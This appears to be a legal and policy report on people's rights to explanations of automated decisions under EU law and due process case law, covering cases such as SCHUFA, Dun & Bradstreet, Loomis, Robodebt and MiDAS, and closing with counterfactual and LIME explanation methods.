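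In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola. The drivers, mostly from Britain, wanted to know how the companies' software had assessed them and, in some cases, why Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the deactivations. The court found that the human involvement in several of them was little more than a symbolic act, so it treated those decisions as automated. It also rejected the companies' claims that trade secrets excused them from answering. Later that year, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling in two drivers' cases.

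Metikoš explains in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg* (2025) that the Amsterdam appeal court also limited the right to information to fully automated decisions under Article 22. The GDPR requires organisations to give information about the logic involved "at least in those cases", which some lawyers read as covering automated decision-making more broadly. On the court's reading, an organisation can avoid the duty by having an employee genuinely consider each case, even if the employee usually agrees with the software.

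In December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, closed another loophole. A bank had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to reveal the individual factors or their weights. It had some reason to think it could refuse, because in 2014 Germany's highest civil court had allowed it to keep its formula secret under an older law. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

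The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would owe the customer information it did not have, while SCHUFA would have the information but owe her nothing. The ruling addresses this problem of many hands by placing the duty on the company that knows how the score was produced. It leaves open how strongly a bank must rely on a score before the rule applies.

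### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice addressed the content of the right in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in such assessments. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least an adequate reason why it could not. The court that had to enforce this ruling asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

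The Court of Justice of the EU answered this question in February 2025. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her personal data it used and how. The word "actually" rules out a generic description of how credit scoring tends to work.

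The company cannot meet this duty by handing over its algorithm, because a complex formula is neither concise nor intelligible to most people. In the Court's view, a detailed description of every step has the same fault. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate, though not compulsory, to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

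The judgment largely settled the academic dispute. The Court held that the main purpose of the information in Article 15 is to let people use their rights under Article 22, including the right to contest a decision. It reasoned that people cannot use these rights effectively without an explanation of both the mechanism behind the decision and its result. Metikoš concludes that the reference to the result refutes the view of Wachter and colleagues that Article 15 covers only the general workings of a system. The Court's reasoning also gives legal form to the claim that people need to know the grounds of a decision to challenge it.

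For the hypothetical applicant, the ruling is more useful than an American notice. Helbing notes in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the explanation must let a person check whether the data were accurate and whether the company processed them lawfully. If the lender told her that it had used a monthly income of €2,100, she would see the mistake and could have it corrected under Article 16 of the GDPR. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her file, which would have shown her the same mistake.

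Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The Court requires a company that raises this objection to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when a trade secret is at stake. Helbing reads this as mostly favouring data protection, though without creating a general duty to disclose algorithms.

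Metikoš is more critical of the judgment. He calls it a "Pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest automated decisions and asks whether the right to an explanation has become a paper tiger. He objects, among other things, that the Court treats technical information as useless to the person because she would not understand it. A computer scientist working for her could use the formula to criticize the system in much more depth than she could from a summary. Metikoš also doubts that a complex model always has a stable "underlying logic" that anyone could put into words.

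He also expects trouble from the procedure for trade secrets, because data protection authorities and courts are already overloaded and companies could use it to delay requests until all but the most patient people give up. Yet he reports that Dutch judges have seldom accepted trade secrecy as a reason to withhold an explanation. A plain-language explanation reveals little that a competitor could use, so authorities and courts may be able to dismiss many objections quickly. Companies have had more success arguing that people would misuse the information. In 2024 a court in The Hague accepted the Dutch bank Bunq's claim that an explanation could help customers evade its fraud detection.

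How much the judgment helps someone depends on what has gone wrong. If a company has the wrong income on file for her, she needs to know which data it used, and the judgment entitles her to that. Someone who suspects that a model treats women or immigrants unfairly needs results for many people or access to the model itself, which a summary of her own case will seldom provide. Metikoš accepts that people can still learn the main factors in their profile and how a change in their circumstances would have affected it. He thinks that those who need more may have to rely on ordinary rules of evidence and suing for damages.

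### Two newer rights

The GDPR's right applies only to fully automated decisions or to scores that largely determine what someone else decides. Two later EU laws cover decisions in which people play a larger part.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain *high-risk* systems listed in Annex III. COBALT (2026), a law firm, gives recruitment, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement and border control as examples of the listed uses. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide for deployers, notes that the company that built the system does not have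 to answer such requests, but is responsible for giving the deployer instructions that make an answer possible.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It therefore adds little for a person refused by software without human involvement, who can already use the GDPR. It matters more to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had looked at an AI system's ranking.

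The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers only consumer credit but gives borrowers more rights. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must then give her a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and let her express her point of view. It must also review the assessment and its decision if she asks. Because the law is a directive, these rules take effect through each member state's own legislation, which applies from 20 November 2026.

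| Right | What triggers it | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which another company's decision strongly depends | An account of the procedure and principles applied to her data; in contract and consent cases, also human intervention and a chance to contest |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with such effects, based on a high-risk system in Annex III (except critical infrastructure), that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
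| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review of the assessment and decision |

The directive fits the refused loan best. It applies whether or not a bank employee signed the refusal, and the applicant can ask for a review without first finding the mistake. Article 18 also requires lenders to base their assessments on accurate information about income and to verify it appropriately, so a careful lender might have found the mistake before refusing her. Article 86, by contrast, gives her a right only to an explanation, and she would need some other law to have the decision reconsidered or reversed.

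### When Article 86 applies

The start date of Article 86 is hard to establish. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then amended the Act to give companies more time. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The amendment postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment neither changes nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated version of the provision on dates, keeps 2 August 2026 as the start date for every provision without its own date. Read literally, the Act has therefore given people Article 86's right to an explanation since August 2026.

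But the right may be hard to use before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so nobody can invoke Article 86 before then. A person seeking an explanation could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could easily have delayed Article 86 if they had wanted to. Both readings are plausible, and the amending regulation does not settle which is correct.

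Even if the right does apply now, the postponement of other rules would make it less useful. One postponed rule requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. Without it, a rejected job applicant may not know that she has anything to ask about. Another requires builders to supply instructions that help deployers understand a system's output.

The treatment of older systems may matter more than the start date. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is already on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the AI Act applies to the companies that build or use it only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union's amending regulation explains that a vendor that has sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model on the old terms, as long as the design stays the same.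 The wording makes no exception for Article 86, so a lender could argue that it owes no explanation under the AI Act for a scoring model from 2027 that it still uses unchanged in 2032. COBALT observes that the regulation does not clarify which changes are large enough to count. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The gap will be smaller in credit, where the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive apply regardless of a system's age. It will matter more to job applicants rejected with the help of an older system, because they have no equivalent of the directive.

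### Guidance and a fine in the Netherlands

The courts left regulators to work out what a good explanation looks like. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) made one of the more detailed attempts in draft guidelines, which it published on 21 April 2026 and opened to comments until 26 May. In *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, its announcement of a workshop on the draft, the authority said it acted because automated decisions were spreading rapidly and some systems were opaque. It planned to publish the guidance later in the year.

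According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft asks organisations for two kinds of explanation. They should always give a general one, usually before the decision, such as when someone fills in an application form. It covers the kinds of data the organisation may use and the overall weight of the factors. Anyone who then asks about their own case should get a specific explanation, which covers the personal data used as factors, the weight those factors had in the decision, the steps the algorithm took, and any intermediate scores or categories. Wachter and colleagues found only the general kind in the GDPR.

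The draft interprets "logic" broadly, as the relationship between the data and the decision. It discusses counterfactual explanations as one technique for complex models, but warns that organisations may need to supplement them. To keep explanations readable, it proposes a short first layer that covers the decision, the most relevant data and the person's rights, with a link to more detail. The authority wants organisations to avoid words like "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had criticised as unclear. An organisation may limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, but it may not refuse to explain at all. If it does limit the explanation, it must point to a concrete interest and tell the person that it is withholding something.

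A lender that followed the draft guidelines would probably tell the refused applicant that it had recorded an income of €2,100, that income weighed heavily against her and that her score was 0.76. That is considerably more than an American lender has to disclose. But the guidelines are the authority's interpretation of the law, and a court could find that the GDPR requires less.

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the rules on automated decisions when it deactivated drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, traces the case to a complaint that a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, brought in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the complaint because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It found that Uber's software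 had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings, without any human involvement.

Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, describes the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR, after one of €1.2 billion against Meta. Uber has said that it will appeal. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many people the practice affected in total. The outcome of the appeal may depend largely on what Uber's reviewers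 did in individual cases, as it did in the Amsterdam rulings of 2023.

The authority imposed the fine mainly because Uber let software decide alone, although according to Sterling it also objected that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023, in a decision on the same complaint, for failing to inform drivers. The difference between the fines suggests that the ban on solely automated decisions may give companies a stronger incentive than their duties to inform, though two fines against one company are not much evidence.

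A fine also does not compensate the drivers. Any driver who wrongly lost work during the events in the case, between 2018 and 2022, has waited years for the ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. Access to data was useful here because, according to Sterling, the drivers' requests eventually led to the investigation.

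### Proposed changes to Article 22

The EU may soon rewrite the article that the Uber fine is based on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second Digital Omnibus, on data protection. Unlike the one on AI, it has not yet become law.

The Commission wants to replace the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a list of conditions under which organisations may make one. The three conditions would stay the same: a contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. The main change is that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a critic can argue that such a decision is not necessary. The change would let a lender automate all its refusals with less legal risk.

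The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. It might increase the number of people entitled to an explanation, because more decisions would be fully automated. But those people could no longer argue that the lender should not have left the decision to software.

Another of the Commission's amendments would let organisations refuse a request under Article 15 if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A driver who wanted an explanation in order to sue for lost earnings might then have to defend his motives before he got one.

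The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has been more cautious. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. That early text is limited evidence of the Council's later position, because its presidency had produced five compromise texts by June 2026, according to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The proposal, a draft negotiating mandate, would have amended fourteen articles of the GDPR.

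The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and deals with AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents. White mentions no change to Article 22. The Council may have left the article alone, but a news summary could easily omit a small amendment.

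Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions will then negotiate a final text. Article 22 continues to apply in its original form until they adopt one.

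## Due process and reasons for government decisions

EU lawmakers may rewrite Article 22, but public authorities also have much older duties, which apply whether or not an official uses a computer to decide. An authority that wants to take something from a person must generally notify her, give its reasons, hear her side and leave a record that a court can review. Over the past decade, judges in several countries have had to work out what these duties require when part of a decision comes from a system that the person can't examine.

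### The older duties

In the United States, the duties come mainly from the constitutional ban on depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Not every decision needs so much procedure, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court told judges to weigh three things:

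- the importance of what the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it from her by mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interests, including what the safeguard would cost.

Under this test, the best argument for an explanation is that it would catch mistakes. Notice must also contain enough detail for the person to respond to it. Courts usually judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so it can't defend an unexplained decision with a good reason it thinks of later.

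European claimants have several legal routes. National administrative law commonly requires authorities to give reasons, and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows them to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society". Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents about a system even if it has never made a decision about them. A court usually answers only the legal question the claimant raises, so courts can require quite different things of authorities that use similar systems.

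Someone whose benefits agency had the wrong income on file could use these duties, although the private lender's applicant could not.

### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the risk-assessment program. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales, which covered misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge cited the COMPAS result when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

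Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check a score's accuracy without knowing the method. He compared his case to *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court threw out a death sentence because the judge had relied on information that the defence never saw.

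In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. Unlike Gardner, he had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts showed the scores were too high. In the court's view, due process entitled him to the inputs and the result but not to the calculation.

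That would be enough to correct a wrong arrest count, but not to find out whether the program gives arrests too much weight. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how the program used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. The court never settled who was right, but allowed the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate.

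The Wisconsin Supreme Court also found that the scores had not determined the sentence. The trial judge had said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in judging whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must always give other reasons that independently support the sentence, but the court did not require anyone to explain COMPAS.

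Buijsman's proposal for opaque systems is similar, but it works only if the decision-maker actually has independent reasons. A judge's later assurance that a score made no difference is hard to test, especially when he mentioned the score at sentencing.

The court also ordered that reports containing COMPAS scores carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular individuals, and that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads them will know to be careful but not how much to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, admitted that the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet had turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal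 in 2017.

### Checking a teacher's score

Ten months after the Loomis ruling, a federal judge in Texas took a much stricter view of a secret score. Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compared their pupils' growth in test results with the state average. SAS divided each teacher's score by a measure of its statistical uncertainty, and teachers whose result fell below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

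SAS kept its code and equations secret from the teachers and the district, and the district never checked the scores. Each teacher received a general description of the method, a guide to reading her report and a list of the pupils linked to her.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found cocaine in their urine. The samples were then no longer available for further testing. The laboratory had described its general methods, and the controllers had been able to question its director, but the appeals court said this was no substitute for a chance to retest the samples. Houston's teachers were in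 the same position, since the district conceded that they could not reproduce their scores. Their own expert had tried and failed, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

The scores also depended on one another. The district told teachers that correcting one person's data would require paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, and that the rerun might change other teachers' ratings. A teacher would therefore also have needed data on her colleagues to verify her score.

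Smith defined an accurate score as one that SAS's software had calculated correctly, by SAS's own method, from the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching, because the constitution requires only a rational connection between a public employer's method and its aim. Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools". He also dismissed claims that the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection.

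This definition of accuracy matters because people can check a calculation without understanding it. A controller who sends his sample to a second laboratory doesn't need to know chemistry. In the same way, an independent expert could rerun a scoring program on the correct data and see whether the result matched, and a model too complex to explain could pass this check.

The district objected that the teachers had no right to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. He wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact. This resembles the philosophers' "explain it or do not use it", except that the district had to make the scores checkable rather than explain them.

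The court only refused the district's request to dismiss the due process claim before trial, and the two sides settled that October. According to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. *Good news vam is dead in houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reposted a union statement that made the stronger claim that the district could no longer use the scores to dismiss teachers, because it had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

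The Houston and Loomis rulings differ partly because the scores played different roles. The Houston district also claimed that a score was only one factor, but Judge Smith did not believe that a hearing officer would disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. The two courts also disagreed about what makes a challenge meaningful. The Wisconsin court thought it was enough that Loomis could argue his score was wrong, while the Houston court thought the teachers needed a way to find out whether theirs were.

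### Cuts to disability care

Idaho used a simpler system to decide how much to spend on home and community care for adults with developmental disabilities. Each year an assessor visited each person, scored their abilities and needs, and entered the results in a form. Software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing it to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

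Most people could follow that arithmetic if they saw it. But when Idaho cut budgets in 2011, it did not tell people why their own had fallen. Participants sued, and a federal court blocked the cuts. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes a later ruling, in which the judge said that a revised notice gave people "nothing more than the general explanation that several factors may have affected" their budgets. An appeals court agreed in 2015 that Idaho's notices were inadequate. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) notes that the federal Medicaid Act also requires notices to give the reasons for a cut.

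In 2016, in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho also rejected Idaho's third proposed version of the notice. It would have let an assessor tick a box to say that she had "verified" an improvement without saying how. If she lowered a man's budget because someone had told her that he could now dress himself, he could not dispute this without knowing what she had relied on. The explanation that due process required was therefore mostly about the evidence behind the score, rather than how the software calculated it.

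The judge, Lynn Winmill, also ruled that the software was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. Idaho started with 3,512 records when it built the tool but used only 733, because so many contained errors or gaps. Its own staff estimated that 10% to 15% of participants got budgets that were too low. Staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, before Idaho abolished the reconsideration process. That figure should have worried the state, although it isn't the error rate for all budgets, since people with low ones were presumably more likely to complain. Idaho had never checked how many people received too little.

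The plaintiffs found these faults by questioning state employees under oath and hiring an expert. An explanation of a single budget would not have revealed them. The court awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in legal fees for about four years' work, which suggests why one participant could not have found the faults alone.

Many participants couldn't have used an explanation without help, either. One service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not even read the notice. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help with appeals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho gave the state 90 days to produce plans to:

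- let participants see the scoring booklet and use it as evidence
- find each of them a suitable representative before confirming a cut
- define the "health and safety" standard that decided many appeals
- improve the budget tool and test it regularly.

The booklet's publisher had objected that copying would harm its business. Winmill thought a protective order and releasing only the relevant pages would solve most of that problem. In a partial settlement, Idaho also agreed to let participants and the public inspect its budget formulas.

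The participants won nearly every important argument about procedure, and the injunction restored their earlier budgets. But according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, the state had still not introduced a fair replacement years after the 2016 settlement. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who helps carry out its orders, to speed up the process.

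### A fraud model that the judges could not see

Unlike Loomis, the teachers and the Idaho participants, people flagged by the Dutch government's SyRI system often did not know what had happened to them. SyRI combined records from different agencies, covering 17 broad categories of data, to look for possible benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. A risk model gave people points for warning signs, with more points for less likely ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off. The resulting "risk report" could lead to an investigation and stay in a register for two years. The law did not require the government to tell the person about the report.

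The government also kept the model, the warning signs and the data used in each project secret, because it thought people would change their behaviour if they knew. It told the court that SyRI was not a self-learning system and used a "simple decision tree". The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not assess this because the government had given it no information it could verify. The secrecy made the model opaque to the judges, even if it was simple.

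Civil-rights groups brought the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, with the support of a trade union. Two individuals who had joined them could not continue because they could not show that SyRI had any concrete connection with their lives. That is hard to show when a system is secret and the government does not have to notify the people it flags. Without organisations that could sue in the public interest, perhaps nobody could have brought the case.

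The court accepted that the government had a pressing need to fight fraud, and assumed that it was not yet using self-learning models. But the court found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify such an intrusion into private life. Someone named in a risk report could hardly defend himself without knowing what had led to it. Outsiders could not check for discrimination either, which was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Officials removed false positives by hand, but this was not a sufficient safeguard because the final selection was secret too. The court also objected that no independent body reviewed in advance whether a project needed so much personal data.

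The Hague District Court did not order the government to publish the SyRI model. It left open whether it could have upheld the law with "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". An independent inspectorate with full access to the model might be one such safeguard, although the court didn't say which safeguards would be enough. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

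### The source code of BOSCO

In Spain, electricity suppliers use a government program called BOSCO to check whether applicants qualify for a discount for vulnerable households. Errors in how the program was set up reportedly affected thousands of vulnerable people. Civio, a foundation that promotes government transparency, asked for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. In 2019 the country's transparency council told the ministry to release almost everything except the code, and Civio went to court to obtain it.

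Two courts upheld the refusal. They cited intellectual property and the risk that hackers would exploit flaws in the code to reach connected databases, which held information about people's taxes, disabilities and experience of domestic violence. The second court also described BOSCO as merely a tool within an ordinary administrative procedure. On this view, a household could challenge a decision in court as usual, and a judge could compare it with the law without examining the program.

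That would protect a household that suspects a mistake and has the means to sue, but it would do little for the many others who assume the computer is right. In its appeal, Civio offered to accept only the part of the code that made the decision, so it could check whether the program applied the legal criteria.

In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) weighed the competing interests and ruled that Civio should have BOSCO's source code. The ruling's published summary describes access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities. According to Derecho Artificial, a Spanish legal website, the Court also treated BOSCO as an automated decision system, rejecting the idea that it was merely an auxiliary tool.

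Source code is useful here because BOSCO applies rules that lawmakers wrote. An expert who compares the code with the law could find the kind of accidental policy change that Citron described, and correcting that error would help every household it affects. The code of a machine-learning program would reveal much less, because the program learns its rules from data. A family also can't learn from source code that the ministry has the wrong income on file for them. Civio waited almost seven years for the judgment, which is far too long for someone who can't pay an electricity bill.

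### What the courts required

| Case | Reasons for an individual decision | A way to check the system | Source code | A human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | The judge must give reasons that do not depend on the score | Only the answers and the resulting scores | No | Yes |
| Houston teachers | Enough detail to reveal an error | Yes, or the district must stop using the scores | No, if the district stops using them | A hearing was not enough |
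| K.W. v. Armstrong | Yes, including the evidence for a cut | Yes, with regular testing | The settlement opened the formulas to inspection | Appeals, with help for participants |
| SyRI | Not decided separately | Yes, or other adequate safeguards | Not ordered | Review by officials was not enough |
| BOSCO | Not at issue | Yes, through access to the code | Yes | Not at issue |

None of these courts required a government to explain how a complex model turned one person's data into a score. Idaho had to give individual reasons, but those concerned an assessor's observations and sources. More often, the courts required some means of verification. Only the Wisconsin court was satisfied mainly because a person made the decision.

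The rulings may offer little guidance on models that even experts cannot follow. In all five disputes, someone withheld information that would have made the system easier to check. A court faces a harder problem if an agency discloses everything and its experts still can't explain why the model flagged someone. The Hague court quoted an opinion from the Dutch Council of State, the government's legal adviser, that an authority relying even partly on a self-learning system cannot properly justify its decisions. That view would rule out many uses of machine learning, but the court did not need to adopt it. Five judgments are also a small sample, and a later section discusses a survey of 168 cases.

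### When the rule is simple

Two of the best-known failures of automated government suggest that complexity is not the main obstacle to redress. In both cases, governments used simple rules, but people still could not get errors corrected quickly.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013, and for nearly two years let it accuse people of fraud without human review. The system looked for mismatches between workers' and employers' reports. It sometimes spread a worker's wages evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for the first month and then honestly claimed benefits could appear to have hidden her earnings. MiDAS sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the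 amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect it. The agency later reviewed 22,427 decisions that MiDAS had made alone and found that 93% were wrong.

Better reasons would have helped some of these people. The notices accused them of deliberately misleading the agency but did not give the facts behind the accusation. A worker who knew which week's income was in dispute could have produced a payslip. But many people's notices sat unread in their accounts until the state took their money, and by then the time to appeal had passed. Better reasons would not have helped them. They needed effective notice and a hearing before they lost anything, as *Goldberg* had required for welfare recipients in 1970.

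Redress was slow even after the errors were public. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the victims could sue the state for damages under its constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer test, because its method soon became public. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and received benefits for the other half. Under Robodebt, the government would have divided his annual earnings of A$26,000 by 26 and treated him as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which he had correctly reported earning nothing. It would then have demanded that he repay benefits he had been entitled to.

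The first letters did not make this averaging clear, so opacity was part of the problem at first. But journalists and campaigners had explained the method by early 2017, and the government kept using it until November 2019. Even people helped by this publicity usually had to produce payslips or bank records from years earlier to correct their debts. The government was in effect asking them to disprove debts for which it had no proof. People who understood the error but had lost their records could still be unable to correct it.

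Some people took their cases to a tribunal, and in 2017 its members began to rule that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. The tribunal's decisions at that level were not published and did not bind the government in other cases, so officials could cancel one person's debt and keep sending letters to everyone else. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way would be unlawful without new legislation.

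The government finally conceded in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, that it had lacked the evidence to demand the money. It later repaid about A$750 million to some 380,000 people. Publicity about averaging had helped lawyers see what was wrong with the scheme, but ending it took a case in a court that could bind the government.

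## What an explanation can prove about a single decision

Robodebt's rule was simple, but a lender with a complex model usually needs software to explain a decision. Most of this software runs the model on altered versions of a person's file and records how the output changes. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works on almost any model. But it can only produce facts about the model, and someone who wants a decision reversed usually also needs facts about herself.

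### Three common methods

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the file most similar to the applicant's own that would have received a different decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed the method in 2017 with the computer scientist Chris Russell, partly to help people contest decisions.

The simplest version changes one fact at a time. Suppose the applicant's file lists an income of €2,100 and debts of €9,000, and the model gives her 0.76 when she needs 0.80. The search finds that either an income of €2,500 or debts of €6,000 would be enough. To decide which change is smaller, the software has to put income and debt on a common scale. It might divide each change by the amount that the figure typically varies between applicants. If that is €800 for income and €5,000 for debts, the changes measure 0.5 and 0.6, and the explanation cites her income. If debts typically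 vary by €10,000, the change in debts measures only 0.3, and the explanation cites her debts instead.

LIME, short for *local interpretable model-agnostic explanations*, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. The software:

1. creates many imaginary applicants by making small random changes to the real applicant's file
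2. runs the lender's model on each of them
3. fits a formula that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each fact, giving most weight to the imaginary applicants who resemble the real one
4. reports those amounts.

For the refused applicant, LIME might estimate that each extra €100 of monthly income adds 0.01 to the score and each extra €1,000 of debt subtracts about 0.013. These figures hold only for files similar to hers, and whoever runs the software decides how similar they must be. Freiesleben and colleagues measure how well LIME's formula fits the model by the average squared gap between the two, which can be large if the model's output changes abruptly among similar files.

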